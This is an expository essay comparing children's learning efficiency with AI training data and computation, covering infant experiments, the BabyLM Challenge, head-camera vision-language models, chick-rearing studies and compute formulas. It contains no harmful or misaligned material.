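The experiment can't separate innate expectations from learned ones, because the players were adults with decades of experience, and many had presumably played similar games. Dubey and colleagues point out that babies acquire the expectations in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Babies have a basic idea of an object by about two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. This is suggestive, but with only four abilities the match could easily be a coincidence, and it doesn't show where any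 of them came from.

The distinction between learned and innate knowledge matters a lot for the lifetime data anchor. If an adult learned in childhood that ladders are for climbing, the count of childhood experience already includes the data needed to learn it. Comparing the adult's two minutes of play with a program's entire training then exaggerates human efficiency, because it leaves out that earlier learning. Only innate knowledge is missing from the count.

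Strong expectations can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Moving and choosing

A language model is trained on whatever its developers give it, whereas a child's own movements determine much of what the child sees. Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether this matters in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963). They raised pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put them in a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around in a harness attached to a bar on a central pole. The other sat in a basket at the opposite end of the bar, so it moved whenever the first kitten did and saw much the same stripes.

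The kittens that walked learned to stretch out their paws as a surface approached and to avoid the deep side of the visual cliff. The kittens in the baskets did neither, although they had received about the same visual data. They recovered after a couple of days of running around in a lit room, so they could learn the missing skills quickly once they could move.

Held and Hein's experiment doesn't establish that data is worth far more to a learner that generates it by acting. Their passive kittens could move their legs inside the basket, but what they saw had no connection with those movements, so they may have learned that looking was no guide to moving. They may also have been bored. Richard Walk and colleagues, in *Attention and the depth perception of kittens* (1988), found that kittens that couldn't walk around learned to avoid the deep side if they had something interesting to watch,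 such as toy cars racing round a track. This suggests that the kittens needed to pay attention, and that walking was one way to make them do it.

Some abilities seem to depend on self-directed movement. Spelke notes that the brain system people use to keep track of places becomes active when they plan and follow their own route but stays inactive when someone else moves them.

Linda Smith, a psychologist at Indiana University, and her colleagues have put small cameras on babies' heads to record what they see. Swapnaa Jayaraman, Caitlin Fausey and Smith found in *The faces in infant-perspective scenes change over the first year of life* (2015) that babies in their first three months had a face in view about a quarter of the time, often very close up, and that this share fell steeply over the first year. In a later study, the same researchers found that hands, usually handling an object, replaced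 faces as babies approached two. Smith and colleagues argue in *The developing infant creates a curriculum for statistical learning* (2018) that babies' own development causes these changes. Babies who can't sit up see whoever leans over the cot, and once they can pick up objects, those objects fill much of their view.

That toddler's view is unusually easy to learn from, because one object often fills most of it. In *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers* (2012), Chen Yu and Smith tested how this affects learning. Parents played with their toddlers and taught them names for some new toys, while head cameras recorded what the toddlers saw. The toddlers tended to remember names they had heard while the toy was large and central in their view. This suggests that well-timed examples are worth more, but the researchers didn't control which toys the toddlers held. A toddler may hold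 a toy up close because it is already interesting, and remember its name for the same reason. Training neural networks on the head-camera recordings is one way to separate the effect of the view from the effect of the toddler's interest.

In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far less data. Suppose a toy has a dial with 1,000 settings and lights up only above a certain one. A child who chooses the settings can find the threshold in 10 tries by always testing the middle of the remaining range. A child who watches someone else pick settings at random would need about 1,500 tries on average to be sure of it. Real problems have many variables and no obvious midpoint to test, so the saving is usually much smaller. A learner also has to know something about a problem before it can tell which example would help.

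Babies seem to choose sensibly what to look at. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI*, a November 2025 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Rebecca Saxe describes a study of 144 babies who watched cartoon animals at home, mostly the same ones with an occasional new one. They looked longer at the new animals, and their looking times fitted a model of how a rational explorer would divide its attention. Laura Schulz, also at MIT, points out that children also set their own problems, such as putting clothespins on a cat, without an adult suggesting them.

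Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks childhood exists partly so that people can explore like this while their parents feed them. Her experiments suggest that children sometimes learn from evidence that adults discount. In *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (2014), Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues showed people blocks that could make a machine light up. After seeing that one set of blocks worked only in pairs, four- and five-year-olds readily considered that a new set might work the same way, while adults tended to keep assuming that a single block was responsible. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (2022), Emily Liquin and Gopnik found that children kept testing blocks that might lose them points, and worked out the real rule more often than adults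 did. Adults avoided blocks that looked bad, so they never found out that they were wrong about some of them.

Exploration of this kind uses more data, because children's flexibility means they need more examples than adults whose assumptions are correct. If Gopnik is right, children use some of the data from childhood to ensure that later learning needs very little.

### Learning from people

The most striking evidence that the source of data matters comes from *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003). Very young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of all the world's languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get much worse at distinguishing sounds that their own language doesn't use. The study tested whether a little exposure to Mandarin would prevent this decline in American babies.

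Nine-month-olds attended 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Mandarin speakers read to and played with one group, while a comparison group had the same sessions in English. Afterwards the babies heard a repeated Mandarin sound that sometimes changed to a similar one, and a mechanical toy rewarded them for turning their heads when the sound changed. Guessing would give 50%. The Mandarin group scored 66% and the English group 57%, and the Mandarin group did as well as babies of about the same age who had grown up in Taiwan.

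The American babies had heard about 33,000 Mandarin syllables. By Frank's estimates, a baby of that age has heard between one and ten million words at home, so the laboratory sessions gave them at most about a thirtieth of normal exposure. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the babies were keeping an ability they had recently had, which should take less data than acquiring one. Only 21 of the 32 babies finished, so the results are also rather imprecise.

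Kuhl and colleagues then played other babies high-quality recordings of the same speakers using the same books and toys. Some babies watched the recordings on television, and others heard only the audio. These babies heard about 50,000 syllables, 50% more than the live group, but did no better than babies who had heard only English.

A live speaker might have helped by holding the babies' attention. Observers rated their attention at 3.5 out of 5 in the live sessions, 2.8 with television and 1.5 with sound alone. But babies who watched the television learned no more than those who only listened, even though they paid much more attention. Kuhl and colleagues also suggest that a live speaker provides information that a recording doesn't, because babies follow the speaker's gaze to whatever the speaker is talking about.

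Later research by the same laboratory puts more weight on motivation. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which 31 nine-month-olds, either alone or with another baby, learned to start language videos by touching a screen. Brain recordings showed more mature processing of the sounds in the babies who had partners, and the effect was stronger in those who had a variety of partners. Viewing time didn't explain the difference. The partners couldn't teach Mandarin, so they presumably helped by making the babies more alert.

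The need for a live person seems to apply mainly to language in the first two or three years. According to *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, a study of vocabulary learning in adults, children under two consistently learn words less well from a person on video than from one in the room. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development* concludes from a range of experiments that by age three, children can learn words from video. Outside language, *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites one study in which babies regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which they regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by hearing a CD while their parents went about their routine.

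The presence of other people seems to determine how much of the speech around a baby the baby uses. A language model doesn't have this problem, because training adjusts it on all the text it receives. Other people's attention could therefore make a distracted learner much more efficient without helping one that never gets distracted, which weakens the case that social contact explains children's efficiency compared with AI. Following someone's gaze is different, because it shows the child what a word refers to, and plain text doesn't contain that information.

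Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, propose a framework to combine these factors, in which children build language from their experience and their growing abilities change what they experience. A baby who learns to crawl reaches new things, and one who learns to point can get an adult to name them. Children also see, touch and hear things at the same time, and each sense helps them interpret the others. *Brains over Bots* (2025), from Rowland's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would take 92,000 years, and attributes children's advantage to how they learn rather than how much information they receive.

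The framework is a guide for building theories and doesn't estimate how much of the 92,000 years each factor saves. Researchers can't measure this by raising a child without one of the factors. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) suggest changing how AI models train instead, for example by altering the order of the data, and checking whether their development changes as a theory predicts. They warn that a model whose progress resembles a child's may still be learning in a completely different way.

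Children in some societies get far less individual attention than the children in these experiments. *Child-directed speech is infrequent in a farmer-forager population* (Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, spent less than one minute of each daylight hour talking to any given child under four. At 100 words a minute and 12 hours a day, children would hear fewer than 2 million words addressed to them by the age of four, under half of Frank's lower bound for all the speech a child hears. Tsimane children still learn to talk, as do the Tseltal children whom Casillas and colleagues recorded in Mexico.

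Children can also learn from conversations between other people. Nameera Akhtar, Jennifer Jipson and Maureen Callanan showed in *Learning words through overhearing* (2001) that two-year-olds could pick up a new word from an adult who was talking to someone else. So children don't seem to need to be taught to start talking, although in all of these places they still have live people around them.

Speech addressed to the child may nevertheless teach more per word than overheard speech. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow followed children in a Yucatec Mayan village for *Language input and acquisition in a Mayan village* (2012). The number of words adults said directly to a child at age two predicted the child's vocabulary about a year later, but the amount the child overheard did not. Total speech within earshot may therefore be a poor measure for explaining how many words children know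 at three, even if it is the right one for explaining when they begin to talk.

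## AI models trained on a child's amount of experience

Researchers can't take away a child's advantages to see how much data each one saves, but they can train a neural network on roughly the words or video that one child gets and test what it learns. If the network does about as well as the child, that data and an ordinary learning method were enough. If it does much worse, the amount of data can't be the reason. Either the child brings something to the data that the network lacks, or the child's experience contains something that the training data leaves out.

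### The BabyLM Challenge

The largest effort of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division, and the organisers give every model the same language tests. The larger limit is meant to approximate what a ten-year-old could have heard and read. By Frank's estimates, a child would hear that much in about eight years in a very talkative home, but would need more than 80 years in a quiet one. According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), only 29 million words of the standard text corpus come from transcripts of speech to children. The rest is mostly children's stories, film subtitles, simplified Wikipedia articles and adult conversation.

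Most winners have changed how the model learns. Neural networks process text in a stack of layers, and each layer normally builds on everything below it in the same fixed way. ELC-BERT, which won the main text divisions in 2023, let each layer learn which earlier layers to rely on. It also trained on the same text more than 2,000 times, although a version limited to 20 passes scored only two or three points lower. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes another winning approach from 2023, which recombined sentences from the training text to make extra examples.

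The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel. GPT models learn by predicting the next word, and BERT, an older type of model from Google, learns by filling in hidden words. GPT-BERT does both, so it gets two kinds of practice from each sentence. Trained on 100 million words, it narrowly outscored Meta's Llama 2 70B on a grammar test called BLiMP. Llama 2 had trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 15,000 times as much text.

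That result is real but easy to misread, because BLiMP is an undemanding test. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, which it can do without knowing what keys are for. People agree with the test's answers on only about 89% of the pairs, so a model with far more training has little room to show its advantage.

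The small models do badly on tests that need more than grammar. One test, EWoK, checks whether a model rates a plausible event as more likely than an implausible one, and the 2025 entries scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Raha Askari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer. Models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children.

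BabyLM models also can't do a new task from an explanation or a few examples. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test the 2025 models by prompting them, but this didn't work. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt forms only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times the BabyLM limit. For some of the tests, each model therefore needed further training on up to 10,000 labelled examples, whereas a four-year-old can follow the rules of a new game after hearing them once or twice.

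*Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Frank making the same point to MIT Technology Review in August 2026. Toddlers start to produce intelligible sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. If you train OpenAI's GPT-2 on 30 million words, Frank said, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid".

### What the later rounds add

In 2025 the organisers also limited repetition, allowing a model in the larger division to process at most a billion words in total, or ten passes over a full corpus. Charpentier and colleagues thought hundreds of passes were unrealistic for a child and unfair to teams with less computing power. They also retrained GPT-BERT and the older GPT-2 design under the new limit, so the table compares learning methods on equal data. The scores are averages over the language tests, in percent.

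| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Best new entry of 2025 | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT did better with 10 million words than GPT-2 did with 100 million. On these tests, a better learning method improved results more than a tenfold increase in data. The comparison somewhat overstates GPT-BERT's advantage, because the organisers deliberately trained GPT-2 in a simple way, as a baseline for entrants to beat.

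The new entries also mostly changed the learning method. The winner on language tests in the larger division was a diffusion model, which learns to restore missing words in a passage. The winning entry in the smaller division hid the words that were hardest for its model to predict. As in earlier years, many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this was not especially effective.

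Imitating conversation hasn't helped anyone much either. In a new interaction track, a larger model could teach a smaller student model. The teacher could correct the student's writing, grade it or write new text in response, but it couldn't reveal its own parameters or word probabilities. The student could receive at most 100 million words from all sources and write at most 100 million of its own. In the winning entry, BLM, the student continued a story and the teacher graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The student then trained on the grades by reinforcement learning, which makes well-graded outputs more likely.

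BLM scored 54.4% on the language tests. The organisers' baseline, in which the teacher rewrote the student's text, scored 54.1%, and GPT-2 scored 55.4% without any teacher. BLM was slightly better than GPT-2 at matching human behaviour, such as how long people take to read each word. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction doesn't yet work as well as training on natural text.

This is weak evidence about how much conversation helps a child. A model learns much less from a grade for a whole passage than a child learns from a parent who understands what the child was trying to say and says it properly. The teacher models had also trained on trillions of words, so if interaction had produced a large gain, some of it would have come from data outside the budget.

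Training on images as well as text has been equally disappointing. No entry in the track that combined them beat the organisers' baselines in 2024, and neither did the only entry in 2025.

The 2026 round keeps the two English budgets. It also adds a multilingual track covering English, Dutch and Chinese, as *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one of the entries, notes that the task doesn't require a complete simulation of a child. This applies to the whole competition, which measures how much a text-only learner can do with a limited number of words and can't show how much a child's other experience contributes.

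### Is speech to children better training data?

Parents' talk might be better to learn from than ordinary text because it is repetitive, concerns things that are present and gets more complicated as the child grows. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) tested this in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* by training the same small GPT-2 model from scratch on different collections of about 29 million words. One was CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations between children and the people around them. Another was a set of conversations with children that GPT-4 generated, and the last was a sample of the BabyLM mixture.

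| Training text | Grammar test (guessing gives 50%) | Agreement with people on word similarity (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Real speech with children | 77.8% | 0.24 |
| Invented conversations | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| BabyLM mixture | 81.8% | 0.42 |

Training on real speech gave the lowest scores on both tests. Feng and colleagues also sorted the real conversations by the child's age, from youngest to oldest, to see whether the order in which children hear language helps. The model scored 73.5% on grammar in this order, 74.2% in reverse order, and 74.8% in random order. Shuffling the sentences within each conversation lowered the scores, though by less than two points on grammar.

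A model did not benefit from training on parents' words to their children, which is evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because those words are unusually instructive. Feng and colleagues conclude that children are much more efficient learners than current language models. But transcripts leave out tone, pointing, timing and whatever the speakers were looking at, any of which might make the talk instructive. About 90% of the archive also comes from children between two and five, so sorting it by age changes the order of the conversations without adding the much richer language that older children hear.

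The same group has since trained models on transcripts of speech from 20 English-speaking families whose children had worn head cameras (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026, *Baby Scale*). The average family supplied 142,000 tokens, and a GPT-2 model trained on one family's speech scored about 55% on grammar. Training on all 20 families' speech, 2.8 million tokens in total, raised the score to 67%. The models scored 50% on basic world knowledge, the same as guessing, regardless of the amount of data.

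Models trained on some families' speech also performed better than models trained on a similar amount of speech from other families. Variety of sentence structure and the amount the child talked were among the features associated with better results, as in studies of real children. The models were less useful for predicting when children learn particular words, which a simple count of how often each word occurs predicted at least as well. Because 2.8 million tokens is only two or three months of speech in a talkative household, these models provide little evidence about what a whole childhood's speech would teach.

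### Learning to learn

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) has the clearest evidence that the learner changes during childhood. Parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese repeatedly filled in checklists of the words their child said between the ages of 8 and 36 months. Frank fitted a model in which the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, and going from 20 months to 22 would raise the odds by 10%. The estimates of κ were between 10.6 and 13.3, which means the same two months roughly triple the odds.

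A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but an older child can pick up the name of an unusual animal from a few mentions at the zoo. Frank trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned individual words. Their κ stayed around 1, so they learned no more efficiently from the last million words than from the first.

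Frank suggests that word learning may accelerate because children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and because they use the language they already know to work out what new words mean. The checklists can't separate these explanations. They also record what a child says, so some of the acceleration may come from getting better at talking rather than at learning words. Language models eventually learn to pick up new words from a few examples, but usually only after training on far more data than a child receives.

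Changes to the training procedure might make that happen earlier. Antipov (2026), in *AI Lived Two Years as a Child and Didn't Learn a Word*, a Russian news report, describes a network that made no progress on vocabulary until its developers added a sleep-like phase in which it replayed earlier experience. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in *Neural Network Trained on Audio Recordings of a Thousand Days of Infants' Language Environment*, also in Russian, reports that a network's vocabulary grew at the same rate as real children's. If these reports are accurate, Frank's flat curves describe language models trained in the usual way and may not hold for neural networks in general.

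### Connecting words with what a child sees

A text-only model can learn only through other words that "ball" refers to round things that bounce. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a model on images as well as words. The data came from a boy known as Sam, who wore a head camera for short periods between 6 and 25 months of age. The recordings with usable speech came to 61 hours, about 1% of his waking life in that time, and yielded 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

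The model had one network for images and one for words. Training pushed the two networks to give similar outputs for a frame and an utterance that had occurred together, and different outputs otherwise. Nobody told the model which object a word referred to. To test it, the researchers gave it a word and four of Sam's frames, only one of which contained the object the word named. It chose the correct frame 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

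Lake told Scientific American that today's models get more input than they need to generalise meaningfully. That seems right for a small set of concrete nouns. The model's success also weakens the argument that children must be born with special assumptions about what words mean, because it learned some words without them.

The test covered only 22 words, though, and a transcriber had already divided the speech into words, which babies have to do for themselves. On pictures of objects against a plain background, the score fell to about 35%, so a lot of what the model had learned was tied to how things looked in Sam's home. In 2025 Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts to train networks on recordings from all three children in the same collection, and those networks also learned to link words to objects.

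Newer recordings have proved much harder to learn from. BabyView, by Bria Long and colleagues, is the largest collection of its kind. An early release contained 863 hours of high-resolution video from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) trained two standard kinds of image-and-language model on BabyView and on three other collections of similar size. It then tested whether the models could match words and sentences with pictures, using test words from each model's own training data.

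| Training data | Contrastive model (CLIP+) | Captioning model (LLaVA) |
|---|---|---|
| Children's head-camera video (BabyView) | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable-camera video | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Photographs with captions | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| The same photographs with three quarters of the captions mismatched | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Both models did little better than guessing after training on what children see and hear. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the weak match between the speech and the scene. A caption describes its photograph, but a parent may talk about lunch while putting on a child's shoes. On their measure of how well words and images match, which runs from 0 to 1, the captioned photographs scored 0.92 and BabyView scored 0.01.

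The row of mismatched captions complicates this a little. The contrastive model still performed well when three quarters of the captions were wrong, so it can learn a lot from a minority of good pairings, and BabyView must contain very few. Captions also describe the picture in full sentences, while the average BabyView utterance has five words. Some of those words probably refer to things that went out of view a moment earlier, or that the parent is pointing at. Unlike either model, a child can use the pointing and remember the earlier scene.

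The results don't necessarily contradict Vong's. The main test of Vong's model used frames from the same boy's camera, while Lin and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar pictures and on grammar as well as single words. Their standard for success is also demanding, and nobody has given a two-year-old the same test. Still, the models learned much more from tidy captions than from a child's surroundings, which are enough for children to learn from.

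Lin and colleagues tested the language part of each model before and after it trained on images and words together, and found that its language skills didn't improve meaningfully either, and often got worse. So adding input from a child's other senses doesn't close the gap in words by itself, at least with current ways of combining that input with words.

### Learning to see from human-like video

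Object recognition is a fairer test of data efficiency than language because it doesn't depend on matching speech to a scene. The researcher Emin Orhan has twice estimated how much human-like video a network would need to match people at recognising the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2021), Orhan trained networks on increasing amounts of video and extrapolated the trend to estimate how much they would need to reach human-level object recognition. The estimates were typically between a million and a billion years. *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* (2023) lowered the estimate to 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years of continuous video. By LeCun's count of waking hours, a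 child has seen that much by about age five.

The first estimate increased only the amount of data. The second increased the amount of data, network size and image resolution together, and used a different learning method, in which the network sees part of an image and fills in the rest. The gap of at least five orders of magnitude between them therefore came from choices about the learner, without adding innate knowledge of objects or changing the general kind of data.

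Orhan didn't train the network that the second estimate describes. The largest network in the experiments had 633 million parameters and was trained on 5,000 hours of video. The estimate extrapolates to 2.5 billion parameters and four times as much video at twice the resolution. It has changed so much from the first estimate that it would be unwise to trust the new figure to within a factor of ten. The networks also need some labelled photographs before anyone can test them on ImageNet's categories, and the video came mostly from adults.

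Orhan and Lake found something similar in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). They trained networks on about 200 hours of real video from one child's head camera, and the best did about 70% as well on average as a strong network trained on ImageNet.

Training on a child's experience in the order it occurred may help vision models more than language models. Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on infants' head-camera video and got better results when the recordings ran from youngest to oldest than in reverse. This fits Linda Smith's argument that babies' own development determines the order of the experiences they learn from. Feng and colleagues did not find the same benefit from ordering transcripts by age.

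### Raising a network like a chick

All the comparisons with children are weakened by the fact that nobody knows exactly what a child has experienced. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University avoids this problem by working with newborn chicks, whose entire visual world it can control. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and try to stay near it, so researchers can test whether a chick recognises an object by watching where it goes.

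In earlier work, the laboratory raised chicks in chambers that contained a single virtual object, shown on a screen from a narrow range of angles. The chicks could later recognise it from angles they had never seen. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood tested whether a network could do this with the same experience. They built copies of the chambers in a video game engine, moved simulated animals around inside them and recorded what the animals would have seen.

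They used these images to train vision transformers, which resemble language models in design and have few built-in assumptions about images. They trained the networks only to treat images that occurred close together in time as similar, because what an animal sees now is usually the same thing it saw a moment ago. The networks solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks.

The chick experiment is the best-matched of these experiments, and it contradicts the common belief that such networks need far more data than an animal does. However, it tested only one skill, telling two objects apart, which is easy by the standards of a child's first year. Getting an answer from a network also required training a simple classifier on labelled images, while chicks receive no labels. The chicks also had to work out for themselves what to look at and where to walk, which the networks didn't have to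 do.

### How much of the gap each cause explains

Learning to recognise objects doesn't seem to require strong innate priors, though newborns may still have a head start. Pandey and colleagues matched the chicks' performance with a generic network, and Orhan estimates that a few years of video could be enough for human-level recognition.

The results for grammar are nearly as favourable. GPT-BERT matches a model trained on 15,000 times as much text at choosing the better of two sentences, and in the fixed-budget comparison its method helped about as much as ten times more data would. Frank estimates that language models get up to about 100,000 times as much language as children, so presumably much of the extra text used to train commercial models improves something other than grammar.

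Models trained on a child's amount of experience still lag behind children in word meaning and knowledge of the world. The data children receive doesn't explain this gap, because models learned less from real speech than from a mixture of other text, and less from video of children's experience than from captioned photographs. The remaining explanation is the learner. A two-year-old can follow a gaze, remember what happened a minute ago and use known words to interpret new ones, while the models in these experiments had few or none of these abilities.

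None of the experiments can determine how much of that ability is innate. The acceleration Frank describes shows that much of a child's efficiency develops after birth, but genes partly set the schedule on which brains mature.

To find out, researchers would have to add one such ability to a network, either built in or learned from the same recordings, and measure how many fewer hours of video the network then needed. Lin and colleagues have set up a public competition that could produce this evidence. Entrants may use only the 863 hours of BabyView, so any improvement has to come from the learner.

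## Which part of AI training corresponds to childhood

Most of the comparisons so far have matched childhood with pre-training. Several prominent AI researchers reject this match. It is also less natural than it looks, because a brain and a language model can reach the same total computation in opposite ways.

### The same computation, spent differently

For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, pre-training takes roughly this much computation:

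Training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11 parameters and trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or a third of the lifetime compute anchor.

The same formula can be applied to a brain by counting synapses as parameters. For a brain with 10^14 synapses, assuming purely for illustration that it learns from one sample of experience per second for 10^9 seconds, the total is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's. The totals are close because the brain in this example has nearly 600 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but learns from about one three-hundredth as much data.

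The brain's total comes out near 10^24, as expected, because the illustration and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed both assume roughly that each synapse does a few FLOP about once a second. At ten samples a second, the total would be 6 × 10^24. The match with GPT-3 is mostly a coincidence of timing, since the largest models a few years earlier used about a hundred times less computation, and those a few years later used about a hundred times more.

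A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find the best balance, and reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that it was about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested the rule by training Chinchilla with about as much computation as an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much training text, and it performed better.

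Chinchilla happens to have used the same amount of computation as the illustrative brain. The table also includes Meta's Llama 3, with figures that Patel used in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

| Learner | Parameters or synapses | Tokens or samples | Samples per parameter | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.75 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^11 | 1.7 | 3 × 10^23 |
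| Chinchilla | 7 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 20 | 6 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 7 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 210 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Brain, one sample a second | 10^14 | 10^9 | 0.00001 | 6 × 10^23 |

By DeepMind's rule, the brain gets about two million times too little data for its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the shortfall at a factor of 10,000, which would mean counting about 200 samples a second for a brain with 10^14 synapses. By either estimate, no developer would train a model of that size on so little data.

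The rule assumes that computation is scarce and text is plentiful. Animals are in the opposite position. They can't live through their experience any faster, and a long childhood delays reproduction and raises the risk of being eaten first, while another synapse needs only a little more food. Selection should therefore favour a large brain that learns a lot from each second of experience. Commercial developers have a reason to train smaller models on more text, since they pay for every parameter each time a customer uses the model. Llama 3 was trained on ten times as much text per parameter as the rule gives.

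### Making up for scarce data with computation

A network with far more parameters than examples tends to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. If brains avoid this, they must have a way of learning that ordinary training lacks. Several research groups have tried to find out how well networks can learn when, like brains, they have many parameters and few examples.

The simplest approach is to train on the same text again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, but further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all.

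Konwoo Kim and colleagues asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) how well a model could do with unlimited computation but only 100 million tokens of text, close to the BabyLM limit. Adding only parameters and passes over the text made their models memorise it. When they penalised large parameter values up to 30 times more heavily than usual, performance kept improving as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. They estimated that combining all these methods could match an ordinary model trained on about five times as much text.

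Other researchers have changed the training task. Jinjie Ni and colleagues, in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), trained models to restore missing words, hiding different words on each pass so that the models could still learn from repeated sentences. A model with a billion parameters, trained on only a billion tokens, scored 33% on a broad test of knowledge, a modest improvement on the 25% expected from guessing.

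In 2026 the company Q Labs ran an open contest, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, with 100 million tokens of text and no limit on computation. Within weeks, a group of models with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Under DeepMind's rule, a model trained on 100 million tokens would have only 5 million parameters. The winning system was 3,600 times larger, and the extra size improved its performance.

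So size and computation can replace some data, which makes the brain's large number of synapses per sample less puzzling. But these methods reduce the data needed by a factor of five or ten, while a leading model is trained on at least a thousand times as many words as a child hears. The Q Labs system had 180 parameters per token, and the illustrative brain has 100,000 synapses per sample. Nobody has published a test near the brain's ratio, so it is unclear whether the savings would continue that far.

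### Pre-training as a stand-in for evolution

The formula treats a newborn's brain like a neural network with random weights. GPT-3 did start with random weights, but a baby inherits brain structure that evolution may have needed 10^17 lifetimes of computation to produce. Part of pre-training may substitute for that inheritance. A child's experience would then correspond to whatever a model learns after pre-training.

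Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes roughly this view. In February 2026, he told Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that humans adapt at several speeds: evolution, long-term learning, short-term learning and immediate reaction. He places pre-training and the reinforcement learning that follows it between evolution and learning within a lifetime. He places in-context learning, in which a model learns from its current input without changing its parameters, between long-term and short-term learning. Amodei agrees that people need far fewer examples and calls this a puzzle, though he guesses that it won't matter much in practice.

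Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel that pre-training is "this crappy evolution", a feasible substitute for evolution itself, which nobody knows how to rerun. Evolution lets a zebra run after its mother minutes after birth, before it could have learned to. Models get their starting abilities by imitating what people have put on the internet, so Karpathy thinks of them as ghosts rather than animals and is wary of comparing the two.

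Patel objected that the genome is too small to pass on much knowledge, so evolution must mainly supply a way of learning, whereas pre-training fills a model with facts. Karpathy replied that pre-training stores knowledge and, separately, builds the internal machinery that lets a model learn from its input. He suspects that the knowledge hinders models because they rely on it when they should be reasoning, and he would like to remove it, leaving only a "cognitive core".

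The BabyLM organisers' evidence fits Karpathy's account. Models seem to develop the mechanism for learning from examples in a prompt only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which on Patel's estimate is 9 to 19 times the number of words a person hears and reads by adulthood. A toddler can learn a new word from a few examples. If a model needs more than nine times an adult's total before it can do something similar, that part of pre-training can't correspond to a childhood.

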